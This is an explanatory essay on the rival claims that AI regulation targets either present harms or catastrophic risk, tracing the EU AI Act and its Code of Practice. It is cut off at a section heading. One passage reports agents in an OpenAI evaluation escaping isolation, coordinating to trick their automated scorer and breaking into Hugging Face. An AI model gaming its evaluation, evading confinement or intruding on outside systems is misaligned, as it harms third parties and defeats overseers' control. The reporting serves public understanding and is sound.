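# Present harms or catastrophic risk: the rival charges that AI regulation is aimed at the wrong target

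## The two charges and why each camp makes its own

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation covers the laws, official guidance and voluntary codes that governments use to try to limit the damage AI systems do. The best-known examples are the European Union's AI Act and a few American laws on the companies that build the most powerful models. People who want such regulation disagree about what it is for. Some put present harms first, meaning the damage that AI systems already do to people, such as biased hiring decisions, wrongful arrests, fake intimate images and invasive surveillance. Others put catastrophic risk first, meaning the chance that powerful AI, through misuse or its own actions, causes mass death, very large damage or loss of human control. Writers often call the two groups "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Many people belong to both, so "present-harms camp" and "catastrophic-risk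 camp" are only shorthand for a person's priorities.

The priorities tend to lead to different kinds of rule. People worried about discrimination in hiring usually want use-based rules, which apply when an employer, a bank or a police force puts a system to a particular use. Those worried about catastrophe usually want capability-based rules, which apply to powerful models however they are used. Regulators judge power by the amount of computing used to train the model, by test results, or by the size of the developer. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

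Since 2023 each camp has accused the other of backing rules that miss the target. People in the catastrophic-risk camp say that rules against bias and everyday misuse leave the most powerful models without oversight. People in the present-harms camp respond that rules against catastrophe do nothing for people AI has already hurt.

### Four claims inside one charge

Calling a law misdirected is different from calling it weak. A critic who thinks a law has no teeth wants better teeth. A critic who charges misdirection grants the teeth and objects to where they bite. The full charge contains four claims:

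1. The regime has real power, so that officials can investigate, fine or forbid.
2. Lawmakers have pointed that power at one kind of harm.
3. People exposed to the other kind of harm go without protection.
4. They go without protection *because* lawmakers were attending to something else.

Only the claim about the cause asserts a trade-off, in which more protection against one kind of harm means less against the other. The rest of the charge can be true without it. For example, a legislature might pass a hiring law and never regulate frontier models because companies lobbied against a second bill or because nobody had drafted a workable one. Narrowing the hiring law would not close that gap. But if officials lack the time to work on both, or if the two sets of rules conflict, the advocates are rivals even if they don't want to be.

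The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes the same choice using two neighbouring fields, A and B, inside a larger field C. If C's attention and money are fixed, whatever A gains B loses. But a surge of interest in A may also enlarge C, and if enough of the increase spills over, B ends up better off. Häggström says it is "far from obvious" which way the effect goes and treats the question as empirical. Survey experiments have begun to test it, though people on both sides often write as if they already knew the answer.

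### The regime each camp fears

The catastrophic-risk camp fears that an authority could do its job well and still have no power over a dangerous model. It might check thousands of hiring and credit-scoring tools, with vendors filing documents and testing for bias, and its inspectors might be good at their work. If a laboratory then trained a model capable of planning a very damaging cyberattack, the rules would not apply, because no employer or bank would be using the model yet. The authority could not demand the test results or stop the release.

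The present-harms camp fears an office whose specialists audit a few laboratories, reading their safety plans and incident reports, while people are harmed by software the office doesn't cover. A woman could apply for a hundred jobs and have screening software reject her each time, sometimes within minutes. The software would be cheap and far less advanced than frontier models, and its vendor would not be on the office's list. She would have no way to find out why she scored badly and nobody to complain to.

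Both pictures are caricatures, but each is right about how one kind of rule works. A use-based rule doesn't apply until somebody uses the system. A capability-based rule exempts weak systems, even though a weak system can discriminate against people. Neither picture shows that focusing on one harm causes a regulator to miss the other. The authority that examined hiring tools might have missed the dangerous model even if it had never looked at a hiring tool.

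### Why some people put present harms first

Much of the present-harms case took shape in reply to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It called for the danger of AI wiping out humanity to be treated as "a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

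Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the next day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic, a war with nuclear threats and climate change were already under way. If existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they wrote, the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If not, why the rush? This argument is strong against a chief executive who signed the statement and went back to building AI, but weaker against a signatory who thinks the danger is some years away and that building the institutions to meet it will take as long.

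About four weeks later the editors of *Nature* told their readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They also suspected a motive, claiming that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The philosopher Huw Price quotes this claim in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which attacks the editorial. The causal claim fits oddly with a charge of misdirection, because it implies that talk of doom leaves companies with less regulation altogether. Even if the motive is real, the main question remains open, because a company can profit from a warning that is true.

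Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, make the case bluntly in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, "an expanding surveillance dragnet", defamation and deepfake pornography. They also list routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. None of these harms requires advanced AI. In their view, language models produce fluent text without understanding it and reproduce the bigotry in their internet training data.

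Bender and Hanna also say how the diversion happens. Corporate laboratories publish research that outsiders cannot reproduce, because the companies keep the training data secret. People who fear extinction then cite it, and Bender and Hanna say the result is to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their example of officials being misdirected is the voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless. This is weaker evidence of misdirection than it seems, because toothless promises don't use regulatory power on anyone. At most, it shows that the White House lost time it could have used better.

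In 2026 the argument came back louder. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September after a few months there and wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10% within ten years. A commentary, the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), replied that such warnings distract from harms already occurring, and gave as examples job losses and the environmental damage from data centres. (That is a different list from Bender and Hanna's. A law against biased hiring software would not touch a data centre, so "present harms" is hardly a single agenda either.)

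The same commentary drew on Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who says the extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies" because they all rest on assumptions that nobody can test. Vermeer and his colleagues had studied nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate as routes to extinction. They conceded that they could not rule extinction out, but found that each route needed human action and that anyone attempting it would have to overcome serious constraints.

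Others object to who gets heard. The science writer Philip Ball argues in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists assume whoever builds the technology must know best about its dangers. He cites Bender's complaint that industry insiders are too readily believed while critics are relegated to a box for sceptics. A writer at the American political site Talking Points Memo also calls extinction talk "a kind of grandiose distraction", but he means a distraction from the many disasters short of extinction that AI might cause. He wants government oversight of the laboratories, and compares the present arrangement to handing the Manhattan Project to private companies with a trillion-dollar prize for the fastest. Someone who calls extinction talk a distraction may therefore still support a law on frontier AI.

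### Why others put catastrophe first

Häggström, who says his sympathies lie mostly with the safety side, argues that humans can build a machine vastly better than themselves at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking control of the world, and that this could happen fairly soon. Unless its builders take great care, such a machine may end up with goals unlike ours. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to avoid being switched off, to gather resources and to hide its intentions while it is weak. Nobody, he adds, has a convincing plan for getting the goals right. If all of that holds, the danger follows more or less directly. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker rejects the argument as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and Häggström accepts that if it fails, there is a strong case for moving the resources elsewhere.

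Price does not need the whole argument to be right. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He illustrates this with the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's managers had claimed to aim for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. With eight billion lives at stake, Price suggests as a very crude upper bound the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Even at that rate, an extinction risk would carry an expected loss of 800 lives (eight billion divided by ten million). Hubinger's figure is a million times higher than the bound.

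So the main disagreement between Price and Vermeer is whether figures like Hubinger's mean anything. Price argues that risk managers always work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and that they have no alternative, since doing nothing is itself one of the choices. He also considers the worry, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, that tiny probabilities of huge losses would forbid nearly everything, and answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Vermeer would presumably reply that a large number with no basis is no better than a small one. Price puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to set the risk aside, because he considers wrongly dismissing it the worse error, much as courts accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting the innocent is worse.

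I find that persuasive as an argument for paying attention, and much less so as a guide to dividing a budget.

Price admits that time and money are finite, but his rule only determines when a risk should be taken seriously. An official with ten inspectors, a pile of complaints about hiring software and a frontier model due for release could not use it to set priorities. Price recommends caring about both kinds of risk, because responsible regulation has to deal with both.

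That attitude is common in the catastrophic-risk camp, at least in its public statements. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, its director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of confronting extinction "as we grapple with immediate AI risks" such as malicious use and misinformation. Hinton says that machines that replace us worry him more than bias and discrimination, but that people must confront those urgently as well. Häggström complains that two critics of the safety movement, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, quoted Hinton's ranking and cut its last 14 words, the ones about urgency. Häggström had expected each side to tell the other to step out of the limelight, but found such calls coming "overwhelmingly" from the ethics side. This is one partisan's reading of the literature up to mid-2024, and he gives no count. If he is right, the catastrophic-risk camp mostly complains that the law has a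 gap, and the claim that attention to one harm causes neglect of the other comes mostly from the present-harms camp.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Researchers used to describe the split as one between near-term and long-term problems. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed the definitions in use and found that the two labels combined four separate questions: whether the harm comes from today's systems or from much more advanced ones, whether its effects fall now or far in the future, how certain it is, and how large it is. The answers to each question lie on a scale, and answering one does not settle the others.

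Plenty of problems fit neither label. Today's software, for example, could entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers had neglected such cases because neither community saw them as its own. The labels also lead people to attack positions that nobody holds. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument never depended on it arriving soon. They actually disagreed about whether working on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything.

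Timing has since become an even worse way to tell the camps apart. Coxon's warning was about this decade, and Häggström would drop the phrase "long-term" for the same reason. The certainty and size of the harms still divide the camps, and so do some moral views. Someone who believes that society should help its worst-off members first has a reason to work on discrimination whatever the odds of extinction. New evidence could narrow the disagreement about how fast AI is improving, but it probably won't narrow the one about whom society should protect first.

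### A hundred rejections and a break-in

Two cases show what each camp has in mind. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, lost his job in information technology around 2017. He then applied for more than 100 positions at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, an American firm, and was rejected every time. By his account in the Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*, he concluded that a machine was turning him down when one rejection arrived at 1:30 in the morning on a weekend.

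In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. His main claim is disparate impact, a legal term for a practice that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. Workday replies that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the case proceed, partly on the theory that Workday might count as the employers' agent, according to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*. Four more applicants have joined the suit.

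On 22 June 2026 Lin denied most of Workday's request to dismiss the amended complaint. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the surviving claims rest on California's Fair Employment and Housing Act and the federal Americans with Disabilities Act, two anti-discrimination laws much older than AI hiring software. The plaintiffs say the software uses signs such as gaps in employment, which can be proxies for illness or disability. Workday denies this and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications". Lawyers discussing the order on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stressed that it is not a ruling on the merits. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

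The other case began over the weekend of 11 July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken in and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign that the attacker had altered public models, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, and did not yet know whose agents they were. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had arisen during an evaluation of its own models.

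Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. According to the summary of their findings in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Much of their coordination was meant to trick the automated scorer that marked their test. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said that agents without proper safeguards can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that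 OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends largely on the company's own account of the weeks before that.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The commentator in the Los Angeles Times blamed the people in charge, who had encouraged the agents' behaviour and then stopped watching. Both can be right, because careless supervision is one way people could lose control of a much stronger system. The damage was modest, and Hugging Face has replaced the stolen credentials. The break-in even looks like a near-term problem on Prunkl and Whittlestone's questions, because existing systems caused it, it has already happened, and both companies acknowledge it, whereas Mobley's injury, the standard example of a present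 harm, is still in dispute.

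## The EU AI Act's risk tiers and the frontier models they first left out

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, tries to deal with both cases like Mobley's and cases like the Hugging Face break-in. It sorts most AI systems by what people use them for. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the trained networks underneath chatbots and coding agents, and places the heaviest duties on the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed only the use-based part in 2021. National governments and members of the European Parliament fought over the rest for the next two and a half years. The record of that fight gives some evidence of whether attention to bias and surveillance kept the powerful models out.

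### Sorting by use

Article 5 bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine of them, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. Eight took effect in February 2025. The ninth, due in December 2026, covers systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a guide for businesses.

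Most of the Act's detail concerns high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its maker intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and democratic processes. The Commission gives software that sorts CVs as an example of a high-risk system.

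Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. A company claiming the exemption must write down its reasons before it sells the system, and must register the system. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that processes personal data to evaluate characteristics such as how well somebody is likely to work.

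Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks for as long as the system is in use, check that the training data suit the people the system will judge, and look for bias in the data. It must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Before the system is sold, it must undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider does this check itself.

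An employer, bank or public agency that uses the system is its deployer and has lighter duties. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to intervene, monitor the system's performance and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and anyone using an Annex III system to help decide about a person must tell that person. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it.

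The next tier is subject to the transparency duties in Article 50, which have applied since August 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a machine and disclose deepfakes. They must also mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it, although generators already on sale have until December to do so. All other AI systems, such as those in spam filters and video games, carry no specific duties.

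### Why the first draft left general-purpose models out

The Commission modelled its proposal on product safety law, where a product's purpose determines the tests it must pass. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, illustrate this with geotextiles, permeable fabrics used to drain or reinforce ground. Manufacturers follow one European standard for geotextiles sold for roads and another for those sold for dams. Under the proposal, the provider of an AI system stated its "intended purpose" in the instructions and sales material, and that purpose determined whether the system was high-risk and how much testing was enough.

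A large language model has no single intended purpose. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, four months after the Commission's White Paper set out its approach and ten months before the proposal. Customers could use GPT-3 to write poems or to rank job applicants. Under the proposal, OpenAI would have had no duties for either use, while a company that adapted the model for hiring would have become the provider and taken on every duty. Boine and Rolnick doubt that anyone could have complied. The developer could not match its data to the people the system would judge, because it didn't know who they would be. Boine and Rolnick expect the organisations using it to be mostly schools, courts and local administrations, which would lack the training data and the expertise.

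Boine, a legal scholar, and Rolnick, a computer scientist, also argue that the scandals of the time shaped the design. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. It was a simple statistical formula with about half a dozen inputs. Two of the few concrete examples of harm from AI in the Commission's White Paper were biased reoffending scores and racial bias in facial recognition, for which it cited research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Boine and Rolnick think these cases led officials to believe that danger depends only on the setting, that victims are always individuals, and that the fault always lies in the data. But a model can help someone write malware in a setting not considered sensitive, and cleaner data won't prevent it.

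This is the most direct argument for the claim that attention to present harms caused the gap, but the evidence for it is thin. The examples show what officials had in mind, but not that they would have written a different kind of law if they had been worrying about malware. The Commission based the Act on the EU's power over its internal market, and EU law already regulated toys and lifts by what they were for, so the Commission would probably have based the tiers on purpose whichever scandal was in the news. It also published its approach before GPT-3 existed.

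### Two and a half years of amendments

Researchers noticed the gap within months. In August 2021, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, urged the Commission to work out how to regulate high-risk uses of general-purpose systems "before these systems become more dominant in the market". The group, which included researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was "generally very supportive" of sorting systems by risk. It wanted the Commission to be able to add new areas to Annex III, and to count harm to society as well as to individuals.

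In November 2021 the Council, where the member governments negotiate, drafted an amendment under which a general-purpose system would not in itself trigger any duty. In May 2022, with France in the chair, it instead applied several of the high-risk duties to the original developers. It exempted those who excluded high-risk uses in their instructions, which any developer could have done. In November 2022 the governments agreed to leave the details to a later act by the Commission. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, Boine and Rolnick note.

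In April 2023, before Parliament had settled its position, twelve of its members called for rules on powerful general-purpose AI, amid warnings that the technology could become "dangerously powerful", as SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported. The text that Parliament adopted in June covered every foundation model, its term for a model that is trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. It would have required providers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy with the help of independent experts, examine their data for bias, and register the model in an EU database.

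The final negotiations nearly collapsed over this. Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed extra duties for "high-impact" models, including attempts to break a model's safeguards before release and outside audits afterwards. On 10 November 2023 Germany, France and Italy refused. Their joint paper called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first.

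*BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) attributes the refusal to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral, the German and French companies building such models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) also blamed domestic AI companies and thought the change of position could endanger the whole Act. In late November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping these models would be "a historic failure". The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and the negotiators reached a deal in December.

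### What the present-harms researchers asked for

During those years the best-known advocates of tackling present harms wanted the gap closed. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, published in April 2023, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues asked the EU to regulate general-purpose models from the earliest stage of development. In 2020 the Commission had cited Gebru's work on facial recognition. Hanna co-wrote the Scientific American article that accuses people who fear extinction of misdirecting regulators. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk* counts 57 institutional and individual signatories to the brief.

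They argued that a firm that builds a CV-screening tool on somebody else's model inherits the model's flaws, but unlike the developer, it usually cannot inspect the training data or find out which tests were skipped. General-purpose models, they wrote, had produced hate speech against minorities and had reproduced phone numbers and medical documents from their training data. If the law applied only where somebody uses a system, the largest companies would profit from products built on their models and leave small customers to answer for them. They called the Council's exception for developers who put a disclaimer in the instructions "a dangerous loophole".

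The brief calls for a broad definition that would cover ordinary software, such as statistical models that can be adapted to predict health risks or allocate welfare benefits, and it warns against rules written only for chatbots. It does not mention weapons or loss of control. Kak's colleague Sarah Myers West said in NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge* that ChatGPT had made the exemption more visible but that many other systems would have escaped regulation the same way.

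Campaigners in the other camp asked for much the same thing, often with the same arguments. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit best known for its warnings about advanced AI. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) based its case on anti-Muslim bias in a language model, leaks of personal data, and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. That October the Institute published a letter in which ten civil society groups, including the digital-rights organisations EDRi and Access Now, asked for duties on developers, as Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records. By July 2023 two Institute staff, Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, were giving both discrimination and cheap chemical, biological and cyber weapons as reasons to require a check by an independent body before sale.

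Both camps asked for the same change, although the Institute may have chosen the examples most likely to persuade Brussels. The opposition came from governments of countries with their own AI companies.

### A trigger based on capability

The final Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply regardless of how the model is used. Article 53 requires providers of nearly all such models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly have somewhat lighter duties. These rules took effect in August 2025.

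Article 55 adds further obligations for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model gets that label if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it has an equivalent impact. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes such capabilities once developers have used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train the model. Ten thousand machines, each doing a million billion operations a second, would need just under twelve days to do that many.

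Regulators like to measure compute because they can do so early, but it is only a stand-in for capability. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model's abilities don't justify the label, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its size and training data. It can move the threshold as better algorithms let developers get more out of the same compute.

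*The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) quotes the main part of Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. Discrimination and privacy are matters of fundamental rights, so the definition includes present harms.

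The definition also covers only risks that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Suppose a CV-screening tool runs on a frontier model and marks down disabled applicants. A much weaker model could do the same, so a company could argue that the discrimination isn't specific to high capability and therefore isn't a systemic risk. The wording also allows the opposite reading, since a biased model that thousands of firms build on does harm at a scale no single vendor could match. The Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to these duties, leaves discrimination off its default list of systemic risks.

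Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. Parliament's version would have made every foundation-model provider reduce risks to fundamental rights and examine its data for bias. In the final law, providers below the systemic-risk line mostly have to supply documentation. The law covers ordinary models, as the April brief recommended, but with weaker requirements than the brief called for.

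### The hiring tool and the model under test

Suppose Mobley had applied for his hundred jobs in Germany, at companies using similar software. Annex III covers recruitment, and ranking applicants from their personal data is profiling, so the vendor couldn't use the Article 6(3) exemption. Workday's reply in the American case, that its customers make the hiring decisions, wouldn't help much either. According to Legal 500, the Commission's view in draft guidelines is that involving a person in the decision does not by itself keep a system out of the high-risk tier. The vendor would have to check its data for bias, and the amended Act lets it process sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity, where strictly necessary for that purpose. The employers would have to tell Mobley that software was helping to judge him, and he could ask them to explain its role.

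On paper, the Act answers much of the present-harms camp's worry about the applicant who never learns why she keeps failing, but she can't rely on it yet. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for hiring software until 2 December 2027. A tool already on sale by then is covered only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards, so a vendor who leaves an old product alone could stay exempt for years. The Act also doesn't give applicants compensation, and Mobley would still have to sue under discrimination law, as he has in California.

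The annotated text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* shows that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory that never intends to sell a model in the EU would therefore have very few duties while testing it, however badly the model behaves.

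A company that does plan to sell a model in the EU has duties before the model goes on sale. It must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that developers plan their computing long in advance, so they can give notice before training is finished. The provider must also evaluate the model before its first release and consider risks that arise during development. Once the model is on the market, the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. But no official has to approve the release beforehand, and no EU official has a clear power to halt a test in a laboratory.

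The Hugging Face attack exposed gaps in these rules. Article 55 requires a provider to secure its own model but contains much less about protecting others from it. Providers must report serious incidents, which the Act defines by results such as death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Stolen credentials and access to internal datasets fit that list poorly. Even where a duty did apply, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack.

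### How much of the charge survives

The catastrophic-risk camp's published complaints about use-based tiers are seldom as blunt as its opponents' complaints. Boine and Rolnick make the fullest case, arguing that tiers built on intended purpose cannot catch harm that comes from what a model can do. They don't belong neatly to either camp, since their list of harms runs from gender stereotypes and deepfake pornography to malware and weapons of mass destruction, and they want biased software regulated too. Clarke and colleagues, who are closer to the catastrophic-risk camp, made the point more mildly while endorsing the tiers.

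The objection was right about the 2021 proposal. The current Act answers most of it, because providers of frontier models on the EU market now have duties even if nobody uses the models for anything in Annex III. Lawmakers have since also loosened the link to intended purpose in one of the bans. A provider can break the new rule on sexual images even if it designed its tool for something else, when such images are a foreseeable and easily repeated result and the provider has not installed adequate safeguards. The rule addresses a present harm, but it takes into account what a system can do.

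The use-based tiers are to blame for only some of the remaining complaints. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas, so Clarke and colleagues did not get the change they wanted in 2021. Brakel and Uuk did not get the mandatory outside check they wanted, either. The Act leaves the first assessment to the company, although under the voluntary Code, providers of the most powerful models agree to let in external evaluators, a provision Gil Gasiola calls controversial. Boine and Rolnick saw a perverse incentive in this kind of arrangement, because a company that honestly reports high risks has to slow down, while a rival that sees little danger in a similar model can sell it immediately. This problem comes from letting companies assess themselves, so it would affect a capability-based regime as much as a use-based one.

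One of their own examples falls outside both sets of rules. Researchers took a freely available drug-discovery model and reversed the setting that steered it away from toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Drug discovery isn't in Annex III, and such a narrow model takes far fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train.

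## The dispute over which harms count as systemic risk in the EU code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose models fall under its systemic-risk rules to assess and reduce those risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk runs from public health to "society as a whole", which is too broad to test a model against, so the Act calls for a Code of Practice that identifies the specific risks. In 2024 the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and close to 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, chaired the group working on technical safeguards.

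The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it is the default way to show that they comply with the Act.

### What a place on the list sets in motion

In the final version, published in July 2025, companies have extensive duties for each harm that counts as a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company first identifies the systemic risks of its model. For each one, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model with the best methods available, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Then it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.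 After release, it must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model to keep checking for that risk.

A risk that isn't on the company's list triggers none of these steps. The list also affects how companies allocate resources. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Measure 8.2 of the Code obliges signatories to give staff, money, information and computing power to the people who manage systemic risk. If bias isn't on its list, a company may still test its model for it, but the company sets the terms of the testing.

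### How discrimination moved down

The code's first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction headed its list of systemic risks, and discrimination came last, limited to cases that were both "large-scale" and "illegal". The list left out privacy and sexual abuse images. CDT Europe, the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights non-profit, called this order backwards. It argued that researchers had documented bias in existing models, while there was little evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of biological or cyber attacks. Devoting extensive resources to those dangers and leaving less for more concrete ones would, it said, be "a poor allocation of providers' limited capacities".

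Part of the evidence for this trade-off claim is now weaker. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Cyber offence now looks much less speculative than it did in 2024, and the evidence of bias remains.

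The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed five compulsory risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale harmful manipulation; loss of human oversight; and large-scale illegal discrimination. The drafters' example of discrimination was a model whose illegal patterns spread into many products built on it. They put surveillance, privacy and sexual images on a lower list of risks that companies only had to consider. In a note inside the draft, the AI Office, which would enforce the rules, pointed out that "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for companies that never signed the code, and that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines instead.

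In the third draft, published on 11 March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to the lower list and now described that whole list as optional. Four risks stayed compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. According to the drafters' summary, quoted in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), risk tiers were now mandatory only for the selected risks. A tier is a defined level of danger, and companies had to say in advance which level they would regard as unacceptable. They no longer had to do this for discrimination. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) describes such tiers as, in effect, red lines.

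### Why the drafters cut it

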